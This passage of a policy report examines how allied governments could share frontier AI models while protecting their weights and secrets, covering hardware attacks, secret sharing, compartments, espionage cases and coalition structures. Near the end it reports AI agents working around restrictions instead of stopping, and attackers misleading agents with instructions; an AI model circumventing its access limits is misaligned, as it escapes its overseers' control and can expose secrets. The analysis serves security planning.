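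All of this assumes that nobody tampers with the machine itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access could still recover readable weights from an AI processor's memory, and proposes scrambling their layout in that memory. In *TEE.fail*, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a device between a computer's processor and its memory and used its recordings to extract secret keys, including the keys that sign the remote proof. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also undermines Nvidia's protections, because someone with those keys could run AI programs with the protections off. A holder that trusted a proof forged with those keys could send its decryption key to a thief.

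An ordinary cloud customer can tolerate this weakness because it trusts the cloud company to guard the buildings, and the chips protect against everyone else. In a coalition, the partner may own the building. Even if the partner doesn't want to steal the weights, a state attacker could bribe one of its technicians.

The holder can make physical attacks harder by accepting proof only from machines it has inspected and registered, sealing them in cabinets that detect tampering, and sending its own guards. Doing all of this amounts to running a secure site abroad, with much of the expense of one at home. Even without guards, confidential computing makes theft harder, because a thief with an administrator's password would also need physical access to the machines. A hidden tap on a running machine is more dangerous than seizure. A partner government that seized the machines would probably get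 only the encrypted file, because the decrypted weights disappear from memory soon after the power goes off.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI started selling AI infrastructure to governments in May 2025 under the name OpenAI for Countries. In coordination with the US government, it offered to help build data centres inside partner countries and adapt ChatGPT to local languages. OpenAI (2025) aimed for ten projects in the first phase. The first was in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

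OpenAI says that under its security terms for these projects, nobody gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and the models run with "hardware-backed security". It also reviews the risk of each new model before deploying it, and says that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain places. A country could therefore help pay for a data centre and still not get OpenAI's best model.

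A country can join OpenAI for Countries without any model weights crossing its border. The programme had 18 initiatives by June 2026, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). About half involved large data centres, and six covered only education. The newest, which OpenAI launched with Chile on 17 November, covers AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups.

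Partners get a local service and can keep their data at home, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such deals often rearrange a country's dependence on American companies without ending it. OpenAI can also back out before a service starts. It shelved its British data-centre project and has distanced itself from one in Norway.

### Briefcases at Los Alamos

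The best-documented case of a frontier company placing weights on someone else's secure machine is at Los Alamos. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's newest models. They installed it on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet.

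By late August, Venado was on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed research on plutonium aging as one of Venado's uses. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, can query the model from their desktop computers without handling the weights. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it.

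Neither hackers nor the supplier can reach an isolated machine, so OpenAI can't send it a shutdown command. But the model doesn't improve until someone brings in a new one. The people who run the machine can also cut off its users. When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to the secure network, several ongoing research projects lost access.

Los Alamos was an easy case for OpenAI because the laboratory already had guards, cleared staff and decades of practice at keeping secrets. It also belongs to the American government, which can prosecute anyone who steals from it. OpenAI was already selling the public access to o3, so theft of its weights would have been less serious than theft of an unreleased model's. An allied laboratory might have equally good guards, but they would answer to another government.

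Companies offer isolated systems to other customers. Google Cloud lets customers run Gemini models in their own data centres, including some with no outside connection. Meinhardt and colleagues found that governments mostly use isolated clouds for defence, national security and critical infrastructure, partly to keep working if a foreign supplier tries to cut them off. They also question how isolated some of these systems really are.

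### Splitting the key

If the weights are encrypted, several members of a coalition can share control of the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but one point does not.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The person setting up the system picks another number at random, say 3, and writes

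f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. The first member gets f(1), which is 10. The second gets f(2), which is 13 modulo 11, or 2. The third gets f(3), which is 16 modulo 11, or 5. No member receives f(0), which is the secret.

If the first two members meet, they can calculate that f changes by 2 − 10 = −8 when x goes from 1 to 2. Adding 11 to −8 gives the slope, 3. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7, which is the key. The other two pairs can recover it in the same way.

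The first member alone knows only that f(1) = 10. The key could be 7 with a slope of 3, 6 with a slope of 4, or 0 with a slope of 10. Every possible key from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, so one share reveals nothing about the key. A real system uses an enormous number in place of 11. To require three members instead of two, it uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

If there are n shares and it takes k of them to recover the key, any k members can unlock the weights. Any n − k + 1 members can block this by refusing, because they leave fewer than k shares for the others. Making theft harder therefore makes blocking easier. Here are the choices for five members, if each independently has an invented 10% chance of losing its share to the same thief in a year:

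| Members needed to unlock | Members needed to block | Chance that the thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% |

A thief would need both the key and the encrypted file. If every government must supply its share of the key, the key is very safe, but any one government can lock out the others, and losing one share could make the file unreadable forever.

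Members don't need equal shares. If the holder has three shares, three partners have one each and it takes four to unlock, the holder needs the agreement of at least one partner. The partners can't unlock anything without the holder, but they can block the holder if all three refuse. The United States might find this easier to accept than one vote per country.

Split custody protects the key only while the key stays split. To run the model, the members have to combine their shares so that a machine can use the key to decrypt the weights and load them into its chips. After that, the model runs without anyone's share. A thief who can read the machine's memory can steal the weights without any shares. Until the machine next needs unlocking, a member that changes its mind can't stop the model by withholding its share.

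The members could program the machine to erase the weights every month and require the shares again to restore them. That would give them a regular veto, but it would not prevent a theft between votes. Cryptographers can also split the weights themselves, so that several machines calculate an answer together without any of them having the whole model. But the machines have to exchange data constantly, which makes this far slower than running a large model normally. For now, split custody is best suited to weights that nobody is running, such as a backup or a model that the members have judged too dangerous to use.

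### Which design assures a partner that access will last?

| Design | What the partner gets | What can still leak | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered query access | Answers, with fewer refusals for vetted users | Saved answers, use of a stolen account, logs of the partner's questions | The holder, at once |
| Evaluator access | Tests of unreleased or less guarded models | Knowledge of weak points, internal readings | The holder, at once |
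| Hosted weights, connected | A local service, with data kept in the country | The weights, if someone defeats the hardware on site | The holder remotely, or the partner by cutting the power |
| Hosted weights, isolated | A service that needs no outside connection | The weights, if someone defeats the hardware on site | The partner, or the holder when a key expires |
| Split custody | A say in when anyone unlocks the weights | The whole file once someone has unlocked it | Any group big enough to block the next unlocking |

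A switch that lets the holder turn off the model remotely protects the holder but worries the partner. Some suppliers also give the partner its own switch. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes their data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects the partner's secrets but does nothing to keep the model running.

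The holder's switch can't recover stolen weights, but it helps if a partner misuses the model or someone finds a way around the safeguards. A holder might be willing to act a little more slowly in those cases in return for a partner's trust.

One compromise is a key that expires. If the holder issues a 90-day key and replaces it every 30 days, the partner always has at least 60 days left. A courier can bring each new key to an isolated machine. If relations between the two governments break down, the holder stops sending keys and the model shuts down within 90 days. The machine would need a clock that the partner can't turn back.

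Notice like this could keep a partner from leaving even if it doesn't make the partner think the relationship is more likely to last. In the earlier example, a partner with a 75% chance of keeping its access valued staying at 50 and a weaker model at 60. If a cut-off with two months' notice meant a loss of 20 instead of 100, staying would be worth 75 − 5 = 70, more than the weaker model.

A contract alone could not guarantee the 60 days, because a government order like the one in June would override it. The guarantee is credible only if nobody, including the company, can send the machine a command to shut down sooner. The US government might well refuse to let a company export its newest model on those terms.

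A partner with its own chips is partly protected against losing access to a model, since it can run an open-weight model on them instead. It has to secure the right to do so in advance. Meinhardt and colleagues expect OpenAI's Stargate data centres to run only OpenAI's models.

Split custody could offer a stronger guarantee if the holder gave up its veto. Suppose the holder and four partners each have one share of the key to an older model, the encrypted file is on a partner's territory, and any three shares unlock it. If the holder cut off access to its newest model, three partners could start the older one without the holder's permission. They could also do so without cause, and whoever ran the machine might copy the weights. A holder could reasonably take those risks with a model its rivals have already matched, but not with its best one.

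## Can need-to-know rules work in a multinational research effort?

A coalition that guards its weights still needs rules about who learns what, because researchers remember the secrets they learn. Such rules can work across borders if they cover only a few secrets, if locks and software enforce them, and if the people who test models for danger can still see the restricted information. Rules that covered everything would slow the research and could hide safety problems from the people who have to judge them.

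### How governments divide a secret

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Investigators check the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and may interview former colleagues. The American levels depend on the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

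Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to a particular secret. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance still can't read submarine plans out of curiosity. A compartment applies that rule by restricting a secret to the people on a list. Officials brief each new member on the secret, have them sign an agreement and add them to the list.

Some documents also carry nationality limits. Foreigners may not see an American document marked NOFORN, even if their own government has cleared them, but the United States may share one marked "REL TO USA, GBR" with Britain.

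Whoever produced the information usually decides who else may have it. If Britain gives Washington a report, Washington needs Britain's permission to pass it to Japan. This lets Britain share more freely with Washington, because it doesn't have to worry that Washington's other partners will get the report without its permission.

Requiring the originator of a secret to approve any sharing becomes awkward when partners combine their work. Suppose a report on a new model draws on secrets from five originators, each of which independently approves 90% of requests to share. All five would approve sharing the whole report only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Agencies often avoid this problem by writing a second version without the most restricted parts.

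A model trained on several partners' secrets might repeat one partner's secret to another partner's analyst, and developers have no reliable way to remove one partner's contribution from the weights short of retraining without it. A coalition would do better to keep such data in separate databases and let the model look up only what the person asking is allowed to see.

### Dividing an AI project

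A joint AI project could have five compartments.

| Group | Needs to know | Can usually work without |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, cleaning methods, the mix of material | Architecture, customers |
| Training methods | Architecture, the training recipe, failed experiments | Who supplied confidential data |
| Chips | The model's memory needs, how machines exchange data | Training data, test results |
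| Evaluation | Abilities, weak points, how developers trained the behaviour under test | Chip designs |
| Deployment | Customers, safeguards, known ways round them | The training recipe |

Need-to-know divisions are imperfect. A chip engineer who knows how much memory a model uses and how its parts exchange data can work out much of its architecture.

Diagnosing some problems also requires information from every team. If a model's error rate suddenly jumps during training, the cause might be a bad batch of text, a faulty processor or a change to the recipe. Each team sees only its own part, so somebody has to compare all three. The head of the training run would therefore see nearly everything, as would the chief scientist, the lead safety evaluator, security investigators and the administrators of shared computer systems. Executives and ministers might see only summaries, but a spy might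 want a good summary most of all.

Suppose a project has 300 people. Ten see everything, and the rest are split into five compartments of 58. Only 68 people could then leak a given method, instead of 300. If people leak at the same rate as before, the risk to that method falls by about three quarters. But all 300 still know something worth stealing, so the number of leaks stays the same, though each leak gives away less unless it comes from one of the ten.

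### The OpenAI recording case

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications.

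Prosecutors say cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that he had also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere that day and found his wallet and a similar recorder. OpenAI fired him. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that the company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

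The charge doesn't allege that Alfozan stole anything or worked for a foreign government, though officials treated the case as a national security matter from the start. A judge first held him without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

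The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that this assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. He entered no plea at his first court appearance, and no court has found him guilty.

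If the allegations are true, OpenAI had a need-to-know rule for the room but didn't enforce it at the door. A lock that opened only for people on the meeting list might have kept the accused man out. Hiding executives' calendars from other staff would have made it harder to choose a room and a time. Regular searches for recorders also help, and finding this one within about two days probably limited the damage. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Controls on files alone would not have been enough here, because someone can plant a recorder without logging in to a computer.

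The case also matters to allies because OpenAI also used the room to brief government officials, according to an FBI affidavit cited by ABC News. A visiting delegation could follow every rule at home and still have its secrets recorded in its host's building.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Meanwhile, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before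 resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law.

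Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that defence on the first day of the trial, and the jury later rejected it.

In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but he upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned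 over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities connected to a Chinese investment firm.

Ding was an unskilled thief, but he still uploaded files for about a year. The 2024 indictment alleged that he avoided detection partly by pasting text from Google's files into a notes program and turning the notes into PDFs before uploading them. It also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have helped, as would letting staff read sensitive files without copying them. Compartments would have protected only the files he didn't need for his work. A background check when Google hired him would probably have found nothing, since prosecutors say the thefts began three years later. Repeated checks on travel and outside jobs would have had a better chance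 of catching him.

Neither case is a good test of defences against a professional spy. Courts have not established that a government directed either man, and a trained agent would probably have made fewer mistakes.

### Different countries, different rules

Allies vet people differently. The United States normally requires citizenship for a clearance. Britain puts more weight on residence and normally expects ten years of it for its highest level of vetting. Japan's clearance system for sensitive economic and technological information took effect only in May 2025. A government can also check its own police and tax records much more easily than those of a country where an applicant used to live. The Americans who accepted Britain's word about Klaus Fuchs during the war could not see how little Britain had been able to check.

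A coalition could set a common minimum, such as ten years of records, an interview about foreign contacts and a new check every five years. Partners would also need to share any doubts about people they had cleared, which privacy laws could make difficult.

Secrecy laws differ too. In the United States, each economic espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to ten, so the maximum sentence depends on proving a link to a foreign government. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 allows up to 14 years for obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power. Japan's new law allows up to five years for leaking the information it protects. A company's training recipe may not count as a state secret, because the US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. And if a suspect goes home, prosecutors may never get a trial. France,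 for example, doesn't extradite its own citizens to the United States.

Access rules are particularly difficult to write for dual nationals. Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, received 46 months in prison for taking more than 3,600 files from an American employer, including technology for detecting missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice. One case isn't enough to show that dual nationals are riskier than anyone else, and rules that treat them as riskier can be illegal. American controls on military exports once pushed Canadian employers to consider workers' birthplaces, which conflicted with Canadian human rights law. In 2011 the United States began letting foreign employers screen staff for ties to restricted countries instead.

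*America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Beijing uses people with family or financial ties to mainland China as sources, and that some of them are American citizens. A passport check would therefore miss some of the people its authors worry about most.

Excluding foreigners would also deprive a project of many honest researchers. Suppose a hypothetical project has 400 foreign nationals, two of whom are spies, and 600 citizens, one of whom is a spy. Banning the foreign nationals would remove two of the three spies, along with 398 people who had done nothing wrong.

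AI companies hire worldwide and often run one chat system and one codebase for all their offices. Nationality limits would force them to divide both. The June order showed how disruptive that could be, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Staff also change employers. California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, while British courts will enforce reasonable ones. A researcher who moves can't lawfully hand over trade secrets, but may still remember which ideas failed. A coalition could pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for six months, by which time some of their knowledge would be out of date.

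### Groves and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. He thought this protected secrets and kept scientists from working on other people's problems. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, argued that physicists had to discuss the whole design to solve its problems. Under their compromise, scientists could talk fairly freely inside the laboratory, including at a weekly colloquium that Groves disliked, but they lived on a remote, fenced site where the army censored their mail.

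Open discussion helped the bomb's designers. In 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited Los Alamos, and his advice, which drew on his other military work with explosives, strengthened the case for the design the laboratory later used for its plutonium bomb. But the same openness let Fuchs learn more than he would have under Groves's need-to-know rule.

In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed work there. Young army technicians were running calculations without knowing what they were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Their rate of work rose ninefold, but they also improved their methods, and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

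Feynman also described a safety failure at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Workers there were storing uranium in dangerous ways because they didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start with much less uranium in solution than dry. Scientists at Los Alamos knew how to prevent an accident, but the army's compartments had kept that knowledge from the people handling the material. Oppenheimer had Feynman tell the army that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers learned the facts.

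### Letting safety testers see enough

An AI evaluator could be in the same position as the workers at Oak Ridge. Suppose a model refuses all 200 of an evaluator's requests for help with a biological weapon. This is weak evidence that it would refuse other requests if the training team used the same 200 to teach it to refuse. An evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about training data can't discover this. Evaluators may also need to know whether developers rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, and what tools it will have once customers use it.

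Compartments also make it easier for managers to hide bad news, since fewer people can recognise it. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites one former researcher who said that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to get warnings out of technical teams in a hypothetical US government project. Teams would report regularly, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Reports would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. Staff who disagreed could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for critical messages to reach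 the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

A fast channel doesn't help if nobody in a compartment sees enough to raise the alarm. A multinational project would therefore need a few evaluators, preferably from more than one country, with the right to question every team. Anthropic has tried something similar with outsiders. In October 2026 it announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

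Such evaluators would be prime targets for recruitment. George Koval, a Soviet spy in the atomic project, monitored radiation, a job that took him around much of Oak Ridge. The coalition would have to vet and watch its evaluators as closely as the custodians of the weights. That is reasonable for a handful of people, but giving every researcher the same access would defeat the purpose of compartments.

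For the rest of the staff, the best compromise is probably close to Oppenheimer's, with open discussion within a small group working on a valuable method and strict limits on what information leaves the group. Separate national teams that never shared results would waste time and computing power repeating one another's failed experiments.

### When models do the research

AI could reduce the number of people who need to know a method. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work. If 20 people directing AI agents could do the work of 200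 engineers, a tenth as many people could leak the method. However, each of the 20 might know more than any of the 200 would have, which would make them more useful to a spy.

The agents also need access, and an assistant that can read all five compartments would defeat their purpose if it answered anyone who asked. Computer scientists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets a program to do what that person isn't allowed to do. The company can avoid it by giving each agent only the permissions of the person it is working for, and by starting a new copy, with no memory, for each compartment.

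In some ways an AI agent is a safer insider than a person. It has no debts or family for a foreign service to exploit, and a company can erase its working memory after a task. But an attacker who found instructions that fooled one copy could probably fool thousands. Two copies of a model are also a poor substitute for two-person approval, because the same trick might work on both. If a company trained a new model on its own code and research notes, some of its secret methods could end up in the weights, and a thief who stole the weights might get those methods too.

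Background checks don't work on AI agents, so companies have to rely on testing and monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that works around need-to-know restrictions to finish its task could expose a secret even if no one had recruited it.

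Existing rules for sharing with allies also give little guidance about AI agents. An agent has no nationality, so officials can't decide whether it may see NOFORN material as they would for a person. They would have to consider where it runs, who can give it instructions and who can read its logs. Those logs could contain material from every compartment, so the security staff who check them would join the small group that sees the whole project.

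## Can a coalition be both cohesive and secure?

A coalition can be both cohesive and secure as long as its partners can get what they want without holding the weights, which is usually possible. The two goals conflict when a partner needs to keep using a frontier model after the holder of the weights has turned against that partner. Someone other than the holder must then have a working copy, which a state attacker can steal.

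Partners stay committed if they trust that the benefits will last. After the June order, the French president publicly said that Europe's governments couldn't rely on AI that another country could shut off from one day to the next (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). But a secure coalition needs as few people, buildings and copies of the weights as possible.

### When does a partner need its own copy?

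A partner needs to possess the secret only if all of these are true:

- It must keep getting the benefit even after a break with the holder.
- Nothing else it can get would do the job nearly as well.
- The secret is still worth stealing.

A bank that used Mythos to find and fix a flaw keeps the fix after its account closes, so it doesn't need the weights. A tax office that loses access to an American model can switch to an open-weight one with little loss in quality. If rivals have already matched a model, its holder can hand it over without giving a thief much.

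A defence ministry that wants AI for cyber operations in a crisis is a harder case. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then a new Chinese open-weight model, with the leading American models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, in one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer cut off from those models would have lost less than these figures suggest. But a ministry that lost unrestricted access would have been left with a much weaker tool.

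The conflict therefore mainly affects armed forces, intelligence agencies and perhaps the operators of power grids and payment systems. A coalition that designed all its sharing around their needs would take large risks to serve a few users.

### Five structures

Under a guaranteed service, one holder keeps the weights and promises its partners accounts for using the model, with notice before it cuts them off. In a core with an outer ring, two or three governments hold the weights and the other members have accounts. A joint site is a single guarded place that several governments run together. Members could instead give everyone copies of the weights and the training methods, or each could run its own national project.

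| Structure | Theft by a state attacker | Insider leaks | A member leaves or turns hostile | Allies spy on one another | The holder cuts access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed service | One site to defend | The holder's staff | It keeps its saved answers | The holder can read partners' questions | Every partner stops |
| Core and ring | Two or three sites | Staff in the core countries | A core member keeps a copy | The ring has reason to spy on the core | The ring stops |
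| Joint site | One site, with more people | Staff from every member | Its researchers take methods home | Spies work beside their targets | Whoever controls the building decides |
| Copies for everyone | A site in every country | Staff in every country | It keeps the model and the methods | Little is left to steal | Partners miss only later versions |
| National projects | A site for each project | Each project's own staff | It has nothing of the others' to take | The motive is strongest | No effect, unless chips are cut off too |

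No structure does well on every criterion. The guaranteed service is the easiest to defend against theft, but it leaves allies the most exposed if the holder changes its mind. Giving every ally a copy has the opposite strength and weakness.

Published proposals mostly fall between these types. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and leading companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models. The computers would be in the United States, however, and American agencies would guard them. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. For an ally, this is close to a guaranteed service with some say in decisions.

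Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies more power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The note's author calls it work in progress and says that many of its details are surely wrong.

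Open global investment is a proposal to leave AI development to companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Apart from adding owners, it would change little about the existing arrangement. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a proposal led from Oxford, calls for "bridge powers", such as European countries, Canada and South Korea, to build frontier models together without the United States or China. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI or avoid it and fall behind.

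### Do more governments make theft easier?

Forethought's note lists information security as both a disadvantage and an advantage of an international project. Involving more actors could make secrets harder to protect than in a US-only government project, but greater government involvement could make them easier to protect than in private companies. Belfield likewise ranks a national project as the most secure, an allied one second and a private one third.

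These rankings are judgments, but the reasoning is plausible. Governments can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Reviewers reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in late 2026, so an allied project guarded by American agencies could well be more secure than the companies are now.

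However, that improvement would come from the American guards, and Washington could provide the same guards for a project of its own. Better security is therefore a reason to involve one government, but the case for involving several depends on what the others contribute, such as money, chips or warnings about spies.

Governments can also cooperate on security without sharing models. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times story cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

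Where a project puts its computers matters as much as how many governments join. Belfield's plan adds people but no foreign sites, while Forethought's puts half the computing power abroad. Forethought's plan would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, but this protects the weights only until a machine decrypts them to run the model. If the project ran its best model in several countries, the risk of theft would be nearly as high as if every member had a copy. Putting the foreign half in a single country would avoid much of this risk, but the other founders would then depend on that country as well as on the United States.

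The Oxford-led plan calls for fewer core facilities than member states, which helps security. But it would also combine existing data centres across borders for some training. Usually, each centre in such training keeps a copy of the model and exchanges updates with the rest, so the model could be stolen from any of them. Abecassis and colleagues also want members to regularly share research findings and the industrial secrets they develop together, but they give much more attention to computing power and talent than to protecting these findings and secrets.

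At first this might not matter much. By their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. A project starting that far behind would have few weights worth a major intelligence operation. If it succeeded, it would need much better security, and sealed buildings and trustworthy chips take years to arrange.

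### The diffusion objection

Forethought's plan borrows from Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to build and own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses.

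Critics object that a project with many member states could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might be enough reason to reject it. Intelsat shared its technical information with its members. Sharing AI training methods in the same way would give them to every member's engineers, and to any foreign intelligence service that recruited one of those engineers.

Defenders reply that the project could keep its membership small, require strict security from members and contractors, and give members only encrypted pieces of the weights. They also argue that member countries would have less reason to build their own models or publish the weights, and that some spread might be good because it would stop one government from having all the power.

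The reply about encrypted pieces is the most convincing on theft, since members can't leak what they never receive. But it also turns most members from holders into users who depend on the project's managers to keep the service running, which revives the worry about a cut-off. The reply about rival projects depends on how likely members were to build something worth stealing, and few allies could do so soon. The reply that welcomes some spread concedes the objection and is unlikely to reassure a government worried about Chinese or terrorist use of the model.

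### When a member leaves

The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters, then among the most advanced in the world, before the 1979 revolution. The new government was hostile to Washington but kept the jets, used them in its war with Iraq and flew some for decades, even though the United States had cut off spare parts. A government with a copy of a model's weights would not need spare parts. The United States was luckier with Turkey's F-35s, which were still on American soil when it expelled Turkey from the programme.

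Most departures are friendlier. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and made allied forces leave its territory, but it stayed in the alliance and rejoined the command in 2009. After Britain voted to leave the EU, it lost its prospective access to the encrypted government signal of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which British companies had helped to build. Britain set aside £92 million to study building its own system, then dropped the plan in 2020. Britain could not take a working copy of Galileo with it because the EU controlled the satellites, but British engineers kept what they knew.

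If each of eight partners has a hypothetical 2% chance per year of leaving or electing a hostile government, the chance that at least one does so is about 15% within a year and 80% within ten years. A coalition meant to last should therefore plan for a departure. The ten-year figure is relevant to long-lived secrets, such as the layout of a secure site, while the risk for weights that become outdated within a year is closer to 15%.

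Belfield sees a benefit in letting members leave, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of "voice" and "exit". Allies without a formal vote could still raise concerns, and could withdraw if the United States ignored them, so it would have to act in ways most of them could accept.

The threat of leaving gives a member influence only if its departure would hurt the project. Withdrawing money or chip equipment would do that without revealing any secrets. But a member whose researchers know the training methods can also hurt the project by taking that knowledge home, so sharing more secrets with a member makes its departure more dangerous.

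A notice period would reduce the damage from a member leaving. NATO's treaty requires a year's notice, and an AI coalition could copy that rule. Once a member gave notice, the coalition could immediately stop sharing new secrets with it, move its researchers to older work and let their knowledge go out of date. This would work for an orderly departure like Britain's from the EU. But a hostile government that won power suddenly could order its officials to hand over their files immediately.

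A change of government in the country that holds the secrets can also disrupt plans to share them. In 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era export rule that would have given 18 close allies preferential access to advanced American chips and model weights.

### Allies who spy on one another

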